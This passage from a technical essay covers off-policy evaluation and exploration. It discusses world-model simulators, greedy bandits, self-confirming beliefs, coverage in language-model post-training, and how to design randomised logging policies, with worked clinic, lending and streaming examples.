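ADWM compresses each observation into 64 numbers. It predicts the next observation with a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators. The diffusion model starts from random numbers and removes the noise in 50 steps, using the history and the agent's latest action. An adapter converts the result into input the agent can use, and the agent chooses its next action. Other parts of ADWM estimate the reward and determine when the run has ended.

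ADWM also steers its predictions towards observations that would make the agent's later actions more probable. This is hard to justify as a model of the environment, because the same click after the same history should lead to the same page (or the same distribution of pages) whichever agent made it. The derivation multiplies the probability of a logged run by the new agent's action probabilities but doesn't divide by the logging policy's, as an importance weight would. Liu and colleagues defend this as a way to stay close to the data. The steering did improve rankings. Without it, the rank correlation on a shopping task fell from 0.90 to 0.30.

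ADWM was tested on question answering, science experiments, household tasks and shopping. Each agent had five versions, which took 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of their actions at random. The rank correlation between ADWM's estimates and the true values averaged 0.82 over six comparisons and was never below 0.67. Self-normalised weighting averaged 0.48 and ordinary weighting averaged −0.61.

This ranking is easier than it sounds because more random actions usually make an agent worse. One standard form of fitted Q-evaluation automatically gives lower values to more random versions. It scored about 0.9 in every comparison, and Liu and colleagues corrected it because the score did not depend on the agent. ADWM's correlation was 0.81 in a comparison of ten versions of two different agents, which is a somewhat better test.

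The estimated values themselves were far too high:

| Benchmark | True value, no random actions | ADWM | True value, all random actions | ADWM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question answering | 0.165 | 0.508 | 0.065 | 0.364 |
| Science experiments | 0.141 | 0.589 | 0.016 | 0.478 |
| Household tasks | 0.250 | 0.792 | 0.000 | 0.778 |
| Shopping | 0.073 | 0.484 | 0.032 | 0.458 |

In the household tasks, an agent that acted at random never succeeded but received a score of 0.778. This may be partly because the procedure keeps the highest score reached at any point in a simulated run, and because training repeated each successful logged run five times. A company couldn't use these scores to decide whether an agent was good enough to deploy. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their main measure assesses ranking, not the accuracy of the values. They also found no consistent relation between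 the world model's errors on held-out data and how accurately it evaluated agents.

The method assumes that the logged runs resemble what the new agent would encounter, and the experiments did not include agents from a different model family. It also needs access to the agent's internal representation of text, which companies may not provide. The log must also record the action the environment received. In one household run, the agent tried to go to a garbage can it had already reached, and the software sent it to a cabinet instead. Liu and colleagues trained ADWM on the action the software carried out, because training on the agent's own words would have paired the result with the wrong action.

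### Checking a simulator before relying on it

These results suggest five checks:

1. **Compare different actions from the same state.** The analyst should find states in which one action succeeded and another failed, and count a pair as correct only if the simulator gets both outcomes right. If 90% of test runs succeed, a model that always predicts success is right 90% of the time but gets none of these pairs right.
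2. **Replay known failures.** The share that turns into successes estimates h, and it should be calculated separately for missed grasps, dropped objects and so on. Even if none of 50 failures turns into a success, h could plausibly be as high as 6%. That would more than double the simulated success rate of a policy that really succeeds 5% of the time.
3. **Report absolute success rates as well as rankings.** The policies should differ in the ways that real candidates do, not only in how often they act at random.
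4. **Let the policy react to the generated observations.** If some runs stop early because the video has drifted, their outcomes are unknown. Should 10% of runs stop, the simulated success rate is uncertain by 10 points.
5. **Run some real trials of the policy under test.** Each should have a simulated counterpart with the same starting conditions.

The real trials can correct the simulated rate:

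corrected rate = simulated rate + average of (real outcome − simulated outcome)

where the average covers the paired trials, and a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Suppose a policy really succeeds half the time, and the simulator reproduces every success but turns a fifth of the failures into successes. The simulated rate is 60%, and the correction averages −10 points. With 1,000 simulated runs and 50 pairs, the corrected rate has a standard error of about 4.5 points, compared with 7.1 for the 50 real trials alone. It is as precise as about 120 real trials.

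That gain depends on the simulator predicting individual runs correctly. If simulated and real outcomes were unrelated from run to run, the standard error would rise to about 10 points, and the analyst would do better to use only the 50 real trials.

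## Why prediction errors persist without exploration

A program that acts on its own predictions determines which outcomes it observes. If it overrates an action, it takes that action, gets poor results and lowers its estimate. But it avoids actions it underrates, so its later data contain no sign of the mistake. The usual remedy is exploration, which means taking actions partly to learn their consequences.

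### One underrated action

Suppose a program knows that an old action succeeds half the time. A new action really succeeds 60% of the time, but the program doesn't know this. It tries the new action five times and from then on takes whichever action has the higher average. The new action falls behind if it succeeds at most twice, which has a probability of

0.4⁵ + 5 × 0.6 × 0.4⁴ + 10 × 0.6² × 0.4³ = 31.7%

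The program then never takes the new action again, so its estimate stays at 40% or lower. Bad luck after the first five tries can have the same result, which brings the total chance of abandoning the better action to 53%. From then on, the log contains only the old action. The program's predictions for that action are right, so ordinary test error doesn't show that its estimate for the new action is wrong.

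Now suppose the new action succeeds only 40% of the time. The first five tries are just as likely to be misleading, but when they are, the program keeps taking the new action, and the extra data correct its estimate.

| | New action really succeeds 60% of the time | New action really succeeds 40% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the first five tries mislead | 31.7% | 31.7% |
| Further tries of the new action if they do | none | about 13 on average |
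| Successes lost over the next 10,000 decisions | 1,000 | about 1.3 |

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, worked out when a greedy program, which always takes the action with the highest estimate, can get stuck like this. Their program has a finite list of possible worlds, one of which is real. Another world on the list is a "decoy" if its best action is not the best in the real world but gives the same average reward in both. In the example, if the new action's true success rate is 60%, the world in which it is 40% is a decoy. The old action is best there and has an average reward of 0.5 in both worlds, so taking it provides no evidence about which one is real. If the true rate is 40%, the 60% world is not a decoy, because a program that estimated 60% would take the new action and get a lower average reward than it predicted.

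If a decoy exists and the program starts with one observation of each action, it has some chance, which can be very small, of taking the inferior action forever. If there is no decoy, the program's regret (the reward it loses compared with always taking the best action) grows only with the logarithm of the number of decisions, but almost any sensible method would succeed in that case. Slivkins and colleagues found that greedy programs fail on almost all problems of several standard types, including those where the reward is a linear function of an action's features.

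### Beliefs that fit all the data they produce

The program in the example had very little data on the new action. But *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) shows that a learner can hold a wrong belief even when it has unlimited data, uses a model of the right form and applies Bayes' rule correctly.

Consider an advertiser whose average sales are α + βx, where x is its spending. It estimates α and β as a and b. Spending x costs x²/2, so the advertiser maximises its expected profit by choosing x = b. Suppose the true values are α = 1 and β = 2, but the advertiser's estimates are a = 2 and b = 1. It spends 1 and expects sales of 2 + 1 × 1 = 3. True average sales at that spending are 1 + 2 × 1 = 3, which matches its prediction, so it continues to credit its brand with sales that the advertising produced. If it spent 2, its average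 profit would be 3 instead of 2.5.

Small changes in spending may never expose the error. How much the advertiser can learn about β depends on the squared differences between its spending levels and their average. As its beliefs settle, its spending varies less, and the total amount of information it ever collects stays finite. Kaji and colleagues prove that for almost every true α and β that meet their conditions, the learner has no chance of finding the right answer.

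The main conditions are that the action changes smoothly with the learner's beliefs, and that it responds to changes in b that leave the predicted outcome of the current action the same. A rule that adjusts spending to hit a fixed sales target violates the second condition, and a learner that follows it may well find the truth. The companion paper, *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (2026), extends the negative result to decision-makers who plan ahead and account for the value of information. Both papers study one repeated decision in which only the learner's own choices make the actions vary.

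Retraining can even make a self-confirming error worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, study models that determine which outcomes become visible, such as a lender's model that decides who gets a loan. In their example, every applicant would repay. The lender scores applicants with a single feature x, which is 1 for a tenth of them and −1 for the rest, and predicts a repayment probability of

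1 / (1 + e^(−θx))

where θ can't be negative and has some maximum, say 3. It lends if the prediction is at least 50%. With any θ above zero, it rejects nine applicants in ten and observes only that the others all repay. Retraining on those loans pushes θ to its maximum, where the model predicts 95% repayment for the accepted group and 5% for the rejected one.

| Model | Log loss on accepted applicants | Log loss on all applicants |
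| --- | --- | --- |
| θ = 3, from retraining on accepted applicants | 0.05 | 2.75 |
| θ = 0, the best fit to all applicants | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Log loss measures the error in predicted probabilities, and lower is better. The retrained model looks excellent on the loans the lender made. This example is deliberately unfavourable, because the model can't predict a high repayment rate for both groups at once. It shows that retraining on accepted cases can end as far from the right model as the permitted range allows, even if applicants don't react to the model.

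Valdrighi and colleagues' remedy is to keep the rejected applicants in the training data and use a cautious upper limit on the model's loss for them, calculated from a range of plausible repayment rates. There is a limit on how far the resulting model can be from the one that full data would give, and that limit shrinks as the lender accepts more people or the range narrows. In lending simulations, the model came close to one trained on everyone's outcomes. But a lender that knows nothing about rejected applicants has to use a range of 0% to 100%.

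### The reverse problem in a fixed log

A policy fitted once to a fixed log gets no later corrections. If the log contains five tries of an action that succeeds 40% of the time, the action has the same 31.7% chance of looking better than the old one. If it does, the policy keeps choosing it indefinitely and succeeds 10 percentage points less often than it would with the old action. The more such actions the log contains, the more likely an algorithm is to choose an overrated one.

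This problem had a large effect on deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks to estimate the value of actions. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) named it extrapolation error. The network assigns unrealistic values to state-action pairs missing from the data, the policy selects the actions with the highest estimated values, and those estimates enter the training targets for earlier states.

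Fujimoto and colleagues trained a standard algorithm to control a simulated one-legged robot, using only data that another learner had collected. In three experiments, the data came from a learner that acted with a lot of random noise, a learner that was training at the same time, and an expert. In all three, the algorithm performed much worse than the learner that supplied the data. With expert data, it overrated actions that the expert would not have taken and soon chose them, and its value estimates diverged. Fujimoto and colleagues pointed out that the same overestimates can help a learner that collects its own data, because they lead it to try unfamiliar actions and discover their actual value.

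Their own algorithm avoided the problem by choosing only actions similar to those in the data. A follow-up paper, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), tested existing algorithms on Atari video games and found that they again did worse than the policy that had produced their training data.

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, examined why prediction errors persist. They based their design on a 1963 experiment in which two young animals received the same visual input, but only one controlled their movement, and only that one developed normal vision. The researchers paired two networks that were identical except for their random starting weights. The active network played an Atari game, and both networks trained on the resulting data in the same order. The passive network generally failed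 to learn to play well. Across 57 games, the two networks preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average, even after 100 million steps.

The researchers then made the test easier for the passive network. They gave it an exact copy of a trained network's weights and continued its training on data from the trained network's own play. Its performance collapsed in all but the easiest games. Other variations helped to locate the cause:

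| Change to the experiment | Effect on the passive network |
| --- | --- |
| Training targets taken from the active network | Gap narrowed only slightly |
| More random actions by the active network | Did much better relative to the active network |
| Larger store of past data | Fell behind more slowly |
| More training on the same data | Did worse |
| 10% to 20% of data from its own play | Gap narrowed substantially |
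| Half of the data from its own play | Gap disappeared |

The first row matters because many researchers had blamed the failure on the way these algorithms train on their own value estimates. Training this way made the overestimates larger, but the passive network still failed without it. Ostrovski and colleagues concluded that the main problem was a flexible network generalising wrongly to actions that were rare in the data. A modest amount of the passive network's own play exposed the actions it overrated.

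Learning from a fixed log may still work despite these results. In 2020, Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi had reported strong results on Atari games using data from a full training run of 200 million steps, while the passive network normally learned from only the latest million. The algorithms in these tests also lacked any form of pessimism, which guards against overrated actions but can't reveal underrated ones.

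### Rules that keep trying underrated actions

To escape a self-confirming error, a learner has to take some actions that don't currently look best. The main rules for choosing those actions differ. The table shows three of these rules applied to the earlier example, after the new action has succeeded in two of its first five tries.

| Rule | How it chooses | What it does next |
| --- | --- | --- |
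| Epsilon-greedy, with ε = 10% | Picks an action at random 10% of the time and the highest average otherwise | Takes the new action with probability 5% |
| Optimistic | Picks the action with the highest plausible value | Takes the new action, whose 95% interval extends to 77% |
| Thompson sampling | Draws a plausible value for each action at random and picks the highest | Takes the new action with probability 34% |

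Epsilon-greedy is the simplest exploration rule. When the first five tries mislead the program, the new action needs about 13 more tries on average to move ahead of the old one. If the program tries the new action in one of every 20 decisions, that takes about 260 decisions. The rule also gives every action a known minimum propensity, so its log can be used for weighting. But unless someone reduces ε over time, it keeps taking bad actions at the same rate long after the data have shown that they are bad.

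Optimistic rules, often called upper confidence bound (UCB) rules, choose an action either because it does well or because there is little data on it. If the action is bad, each new try lowers its upper limit. With a fixed 95% limit, however, five failures in five tries would lower the limit to 43%, and the program would abandon the new action for good. Standard versions therefore raise the limits slowly as more decisions are made, so that a neglected action eventually gets another try.

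Thompson sampling takes each action with the probability that it is the best, given the data. The 34% in the table comes from treating all success rates as equally plausible at the start. After five failures in five tries, the figure would be 1.6%, so Thompson sampling would still occasionally take the action.

Crude exploration can be enough. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) considers a controller that fits a model of an unknown linear system to past data and then acts as if the model were exactly right. With epsilon-greedy exploration, the controller's regret over T steps grows roughly as √T, which is close to the best possible rate.

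### When varied states do the exploring

Sometimes the differences between cases supply the variation that exploration would otherwise have to create. This is attractive in medicine, where giving a patient a treatment that looks inferior may be unethical. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, proved that a greedy program can learn as fast as any other if there are two actions, rewards are linear in the state, and the states are varied enough. For a state vector x, "varied enough" means that for every vector u,

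smallest eigenvalue of E[ x xᵀ 1{xᵀu ≥ 0} ] ≥ λ0 > 0

Here u can be any difference between the program's estimates for the two actions, so xᵀu ≥ 0 selects the cases where one action looks at least as good as the other. The condition requires those cases to vary in every direction, no matter how wrong the estimates are.

Suppose a shop codes new customers as x = 1 and returning customers as x = −1, and its model predicts that an offer changes spending by βx. If the model underrates the offer for new customers, it overrates it for returning ones. The shop then shows the offer to returning customers, and the results reveal the error. But if each offer's effect also includes an amount that is the same for all customers, this correction may not happen. An unlucky start can make an offer look bad for everyone, so the shop stops showing it and collects no more data on it.

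Without enough variety, or with more than two actions, the greedy program may still succeed, but it can also fail permanently. Bastani and colleagues therefore proposed a method that starts out greedy and explores only if its estimates aren't improving at the expected rate. They also cite a comparison by Bietti and colleagues on 524 public datasets, in which a greedy program had lower regret than a wide range of other methods on more than 400. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) strengthened the theory by showing that, with sufficiently diverse data, the greedy program nearly matches the best possible method on the same problem.

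All of these proofs rely on a model that uses data from one state to make predictions about another. Slivkins and colleagues found that if the only assumption is that similar states and actions have similar rewards, greedy learning fails on almost all problems, even when the states vary. Likewise, the variety of patients in the invented clinic would help only if the model correctly related mild cases to severe ones.

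### Coverage that a learner can create

An analyst with a fixed log needs the log to have good coverage. A learner that can act doesn't start with such a log, but it can try to produce one. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, asked when this is feasible and introduced a measure called coverability. It is the lowest value that the largest concentrability coefficient of any policy could have, if someone who understood the environment perfectly designed the data:

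coverability = min over data distributions of (max over policies π of Cπ)

For decisions in sequence, the measure takes the worst step. It also equals a sum over all state-action pairs:

coverability = Σx,a (highest probability with which any policy reaches x and takes a)

In the clinic, some policy treats every mild patient and another treats none, so the two pairs for mild patients contribute 0.8 each. The two pairs for severe patients contribute 0.2 each, and the total is 2. Tossing a coin for every patient would produce data with a coefficient of 2. The clinic's existing log has a coefficient of 20 for the policy of treating nobody, so its poor coverage comes from the doctors' choices rather than from any difficulty in the clinic itself.

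Xie and colleagues proved that low coverability makes efficient exploration possible even if the learner doesn't know which data distribution would be good. Their proof uses an existing optimistic algorithm called GOLF. After each episode, the algorithm discards every value function that fits the data badly, then follows the remaining one that promises the highest reward. If the promise is false, following it tends to produce the data that rule it out. With a class F of value functions that satisfies Bellman completeness, the algorithm's average shortfall over T episodes of H steps is at most about

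H × √(coverability × log|F| / T)

up to logarithmic factors. The number of states doesn't appear. Adding irrelevant detail to what the learner observes, such as a moving background in a camera image, doesn't raise coverability either.

Weaker forms of coverage that are enough for learning from a log don't have this property. Pessimistic methods can work with data that cover only the best policy. Such data exist for every problem, because following the best policy would produce them, so their existence doesn't show how hard that policy is to find. For example, a lock with a million possible codes has a coverability of a million. The owner's log covers the right code, but someone without the log would need about 500,000 attempts on average to find it.

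Another weaker condition requires the data to reveal only the errors that functions in the class could make, not to cover every pair. Xie and colleagues constructed problems that meet this condition with a modest coefficient C, but where the number of episodes any learner needs still grows exponentially with H, exponentially with C, or linearly with the number of states, whichever is smallest.

### Rare responses in language models

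Developers first train a language model to predict text, then often improve it with reinforcement learning in a stage called post-training. The model generates responses, a checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. If the model never generates a correct response, a checker that only marks answers right or wrong gives it nothing to learn from.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure how well a model π̂ is prepared for this stage by comparing it with a policy π that gives good responses. Their measure is the probability, over prompts x and responses y from π, that

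π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N

This ratio is an importance weight, with the model as the logging policy. A low value is provably necessary and sufficient for success when the model generates about N responses and a checker picks the best.

Cross-entropy, the usual test error for language models, can rank models in the opposite order. Suppose each prompt has one right answer. Model A gives that answer a probability of 50% on every prompt, while Model B gives it 99% on 19 prompts in 20 and 0.1% on the rest.

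| | Cross-entropy | Right in one attempt | Right at least once in 100 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 0.69 | 50% | almost 100% |
| Model B | 0.35 | 94% | 95.5% |

B has the lower test error and is better when allowed only one attempt. But on the hard prompts, reinforcement learning would have something to reinforce in A and almost nothing in B. In an experiment on reasoning about graphs, Chen and colleagues found that coverage sometimes got worse during training while the model's fit to the data distribution kept improving. Their main theoretical results, however, show that ordinary training on text tends to produce good coverage, and can do so with less data than low cross-entropy requires.

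Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested the effect of the starting probability directly. They rewarded models for producing a specific film quotation, with no credit for near misses. They first trained some copies on the quotation to make it more probable.

| Model | Probability before | Average responses per success | Probability after |
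| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 28 | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 208 | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 323 | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained on the quotation first | 14.04% | 7 | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, trained on the quotation first | 7.96% | 13 | 92.5% |

Clay and colleagues count the run that started from about 0.5% as a failure, although the probability rose twentyfold. In the last two rows, the same small models succeeded from a higher starting point, which suggests that their size was not the obstacle. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, never produced the quotation in tests before or after post-training.

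These results don't establish a threshold for other tasks. On a competition mathematics problem, a model that started with a 3.9% success rate reached only 10.2% with right-or-wrong rewards, although a similar starting rate had been enough for the quotation. With partial credit for five steps towards the solution, it reached 92.2%. Partial credit for near misses also raised Qwen3-1.7B's success rate on the quotation to almost 50%. Such rewards make exploration easier, but the researchers could write them only because they already knew the answer.

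Good coverage at the start can also disappear during training. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call this coverage collapse in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*. Suppose a model gives the best response (reward 1) a probability of one in six and a slightly worse one (reward 0.9) a probability of one half, and spreads the rest over many worthless responses. A small step of REINFORCE, the basic method behind many post-training algorithms, raises the average reward. But the best response becomes less likely, because the step strengthens the common response more.

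Huang and colleagues constructed a problem in which this continues until the best response has almost vanished, after which the number of steps needed to recover grows exponentially with the required accuracy. The result holds even when the algorithm is given the exact average effect of each step, so random sampling isn't the cause. Penalising distance from the original model doesn't prevent the collapse, since a penalty weak enough to permit real improvement also permits the loss of coverage. They instead penalise distance from a recent version of the model, which they update regularly. The model then improves in small steps, and they prove that several algorithms of this type retain the benefit of good initial coverage.

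Robot policies show a similar conflict between reliability and coverage. In *Beyond Validation Loss*, Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) saved versions of each policy during training on demonstrations and measured how often each version succeeded at least once in several attempts from the same starting position. This rate peaked early and then declined, while the success rate for a single attempt kept improving or held steady. Later versions became more reliable from easy starting positions but lost the occasional successes that earlier versions had from hard ones.

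The researchers then compared an earlier version with the final one, choosing two that succeeded about equally often in a single attempt. Each version generated the same number of runs in simulation, and the researchers trained new policies on the original demonstrations plus the successful runs. On a threading task, the new policy succeeded in 37.1% of single attempts when those runs came from the earlier version and 32.1% when they came from the final one. On a task of tidying away a mug, it succeeded in 55.8% and 50.2%. The earlier version was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning. This advantage depended on the two versions being about equally reliable. Much earlier versions, which succeeded less often in a single attempt, overtook the others only on some tasks and with enough further training.

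## Collecting data that can test the predictions

Many gaps in a log exist because nobody took the rare action, so an organisation that controls its own decisions can fill them by taking it. It has to decide how often to do so, in which cases, and how much harm or lost revenue to accept.

### Adding randomness and recording it

The simplest method is epsilon-greedy exploration. If random draws make up a share ε of decisions and k actions are allowed, the propensity is

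π0(a|x) = (1 − ε) × 1{a is the usual action} + ε/k

The program that makes the decisions should save the state, the action and the propensity at the moment of the decision, and add the outcome later.

*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft service that does this and several ways such records go wrong. A log may store a link to a database entry instead of the state itself, and another process may update the entry before anyone trains on it. On the news site MSN, editors sometimes override the program's choice of story. If the log then pairs the editors' choice with the program's propensity, the weight is wrong. Some stories attract clicks faster than others, so using the data too early favours them. The service therefore waits the same amount of time for every outcome (ten minutes on MSN) before it releases the record.

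MSN chose a story at random for 33% of decisions. In a two-week A/B test, the service still raised clicks on one section of the home page by more than 25% compared with the editors' ordering.

When a hospital assigns treatments at random, doctors must be free to override the assignment. The log should then record both the treatment assigned and the treatment given. Comparing patients by assigned treatment gives an unbiased estimate of the effect of assignment, but excluding patients whose doctors overrode it would bring back the bias from doctors choosing treatments based on patients' conditions.

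### What the data cost

Suppose the invented clinic wants to know what share of severe patients would recover without treatment. The 95% margin of error for a rate p among n patients is about 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n), which is widest at p = 50%. A margin of 5 percentage points therefore takes up to

1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 385 patients

A fifth of the clinic's patients are severe, and only some of them would go untreated, so the clinic has to see many more patients than the number of untreated severe patients the test needs.

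| Margin of error | Severe untreated patients | All patients, if 5% of severe cases go untreated at random | All patients, if 20% do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 points | 97 | 9,700 | 2,425 |
| 5 points | 385 | 38,500 | 9,625 |
| 2 points | 2,401 | 240,100 | 60,025 |

The answer comes four times sooner at the higher rate, but 385 severe patients go untreated at either rate. If 70% of severe patients recover with treatment and 30% without it, about 154 fewer patients recover than if all 385 had been treated.

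The clinic may not need such a precise answer. To reject the policy of treating nobody, it only has to show that untreated patients recover less often than the 70% who recover with treatment. Suppose it randomly chooses 20 severe patients to leave untreated and rejects the policy if ten or fewer recover. The clinic then has a 98% chance of rejecting the policy if the true recovery rate without treatment is 30%, and only a 5% chance of rejecting it by mistake if the rate is 70%. At a true rate of 30%, about eight fewer patients would recover than if all 20 were treated, compared with 154 fewer in the more precise test.

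Collecting data by approving loans at random can be expensive. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, a lender that had approved 1,967 small loans in Spain at random. Of these loans, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of the loans Monedo had approved in the normal way, so the random sample contained about 530 more bad loans than the same number of normal approvals would have.

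In return, the researchers could check several methods of estimating how well a credit model would perform on all applicants. The table shows each method's typical error.

| Method | Error in the model's ranking accuracy (AUC) | Error in the share of bad loans among those it would approve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test on approved applicants only | 0.123 | 3.6 points |
| Reweight approved applicants | 0.128 | 3.2 points |
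| Doubly robust, adapted to lending | not available | 11.7 points |
| Add prior estimates of rejected applicants' risk | 0.011 | 1.3 points |

The doubly robust estimator, usually a sensible default, did worst on bad loans. Kozodoi and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of predicting outcomes from 2,409 variables and to the changes they made to adapt the estimator to lending, where rejected applicants have no recorded outcomes. Without the random loans, nobody could have known which estimates in the table were accurate.

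### Choosing where to randomise

Randomising is most useful in states where the estimate is uncertain enough that new data could change the decision, and where the worse action would do tolerable harm. The clinic's mild patients don't qualify because the log already has 400 treated and 7,600 untreated ones. The most severe patients don't qualify because going untreated could seriously harm them. The best candidates are borderline patients, about whom doctors disagree.

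A tie-breaker design follows this reasoning. It ranks people by a score, gives the action to those at the top, withholds it from those at the bottom, and assigns it at random to those in the middle. Owen and Varian (2018), in *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design*, analyse the trade-off between learning about an action and benefiting from it immediately. The table shows this trade-off for evenly spread scores, when half of the people receive the action and its benefit rises linearly with the score.

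| Share randomised | Records needed, compared with randomising everyone | Share of the immediate gain from targeting that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.0 times | 100% |
| Middle 20% | 3.2 times | 96% |
| Middle 50% | 1.7 times | 75% |
| Everyone | 1 | 0% |

Randomising the middle half cuts the data needed by more than half compared with a fixed cut-off, but gives up a quarter of the gain. These figures depend on the straight-line assumption. The design still extrapolates for people at the extremes, so it wouldn't show how the clinic's sickest patients fare untreated.

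An organisation can also learn more from the same amount of randomisation by choosing how to divide it among the actions in each state. Zhu and Kveton (2021), in *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning*, show that mixing the current policy with uniformly random choices is safe but gathers less information than it could. Suppose the current policy takes three actions with probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, and the organisation is willing to reassign 10% of decisions. Spreading these evenly raises the rarest action's probability to 7.8%. Zhu and Kveton's alternative, water-filling, gives the reassigned probability to the least-used actions first. The probabilities become 72%, 14% and 14%, and the largest possible importance weight is about 7, compared with about 13 when the decisions are spread evenly. As long as rewards can't be negative, both methods keep at least 90%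 of the current policy's average reward.

### Consent and the alternatives to randomising

Patients need to know that a random draw may decide their treatment, what the alternatives are, and that they can leave. Patients who agree may differ from those who refuse, so the clinic should record the characteristics of both groups and describe the result as an estimate for people like those who agreed.

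Clinical trials of AI have mostly involved modest risks. *Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials* covers 114 trials and rates 62 as low risk, 49 as medium and three as high. But consent alone doesn't make it acceptable to withhold a treatment that doctors have good reason to think works. Doctors generally randomise only when there is real uncertainty about which option is better.

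A narrower trial may avoid the problem. The pneumonia researchers rejected a trial of home treatment, but they could in principle have restricted it to the kinds of patient whom doctors already treated both at home and in hospital. A clinic can also test a smaller change, such as a lower dose or a short delay with treatment on standby, or it can randomise a reminder to doctors and leave the treatment to their judgement.

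If no randomisation is acceptable, the clinic can use regression discontinuity, which *Multivariate Tie-breaker Designs* (2022) describes as common when analysts had no control over the treatment. It can also compare strict and lenient doctors, use records from hospitals with different practices, or calculate bounds instead of a single estimate. Each of these methods requires assumptions that randomisation would make unnecessary.

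### Designing a logging policy for a particular question

Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, work out which propensities give the most precise weighted estimate of a target policy's value. Their paper, from May 2026, covers outcomes that are either success (1) or failure (0). In a single state, if action a succeeds with probability μ(a), the variance of the estimate is

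(1/n) { Σa π(a)² μ(a) / π0(a) − V(π)² }

An action adds a lot of variance if the target policy takes it often, it succeeds often, and the logging policy takes it seldom. The success rate matters because a failure contributes zero to the weighted total, whatever its weight, while a success contributes its whole weight. The variance is lowest when

π0(a) is proportional to π(a) × √μ(a)

This creates a tension between actions with high rewards and actions the target policy will take. In Douglas and colleagues' example, a streaming service can recommend one of two items. Users play item A 90% of the time and item B 10% of the time. The target policy could be one of two: the first recommends A 90% of the time, and the second recommends B 90% of the time. The last two columns show the variance multiplied by n.

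| Logging policy's probability of A | Plays per 100 recommendations | Target mostly recommends A | Target mostly recommends B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 18 | 6.62 | 0.15 |
| 25% | 30 | 2.24 | **0.11** |
| 50% | 50 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| 90% | 82 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| 96% | 87 | **0.11** | 2.24 |

If the target policy favours the popular item, A, then showing A both earns more reward and collects data on the action the target usually takes, so the best logging policy shows A 96% of the time. If the target favours B, these two goals conflict, and the best compromise is to show A 25% of the time. In both cases, the best logging policy cuts the variance by about 24% compared with running the target policy, and users play more of what it recommends. *Safe Exploration for Efficient Policy Evaluation and Comparison* (2022) also found that running the target policy isn't always the best way to evaluate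 it, for example when the aim is to compare it with an existing policy.

A company that will evaluate several policies can replace π(a) in the formula with the square root of the average of π(a)² across those policies. If the two streaming policies are equally likely, this gives A a probability of 75% and a variance of 0.30 for both policies. If the company knows nothing about the rewards, it can minimise the worst possible error by collecting data with the target policy, or by giving every action equal probability if it doesn't know the target policy either. When it has only rough predictions of the rewards, Douglas and colleagues recommend moving them towards their average before using them in the formula.

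In one of their simulations, with 10,000 actions, 1,000 records from a well-chosen logging policy were as informative as 100,000 from uniformly random choices. That logging policy used the ten actions with the highest predicted rewards, and the target policy used the ten with the highest true rewards. The gain therefore depended on knowing roughly which actions had the highest rewards, and an analyst of rarely taken actions may not know this.

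The preference for successful actions also depends on the estimator and on how outcomes are scored. If a hospital recorded death as 1 and survival as 0, the same formula would lead it to use the deadlier treatment more often. A doubly robust estimator with an accurate outcome model would not have this problem, because the best way to collect data would then depend on how variable each action's outcomes are. Success rates of 90% and 10% produce equally variable outcomes, so running the target policy would be best in the streaming example. Douglas and colleagues leave such estimators to future work, and their evidence so far comes from theory and simulation.

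If a policy always takes the same action in a given state, then under the formula, the best way to collect data is to follow that policy. For example, the most precise way to evaluate a policy of treating nobody would be to withhold treatment from every patient. In the clinic, the limit on harm therefore matters more than getting the most precise estimate.

### Buying guesses about missing outcomes

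An analyst can also ask people or language models what would have happened under another action. *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues, 2026) studies how to spend a limited budget on such guesses, which it calls counterfactual annotations.

Their October 2026 paper uses a doubly robust estimator. The annotations help fit the outcome model, but the weighted correction uses only real outcomes. Biased annotations therefore don't bias the estimate of the policy's value, provided the propensities are known and every action the target policy might take has some chance of appearing in the log. They can still make the estimate noisier by increasing the outcome model's errors, which the correction multiplies by large weights.

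Suppose the clinic fits its outcome model to 1,000 records, of which ten concern severe untreated patients. Their scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, and a doctor's guesses vary by the same amount. For the policy of treating nobody, Xiang and colleagues' formulas give these results:

| Average error of the doctor's guesses | Best number of guesses to buy |
| --- | --- |
| None | As many as possible |
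| 0.05 | Two or three; more than six is worse than none |
| More than about 0.105 | None |

If a doctor believes that severe patients would score 0.5 without treatment, when the truth is 0.3, even the doctor's first guess would make the estimate worse. This error is plausible because doctors who almost always treat severe patients have seldom seen one go untreated. Combining guesses from several annotators helps if their biases run in opposite directions, but doctors at one clinic may all share a mistaken belief.

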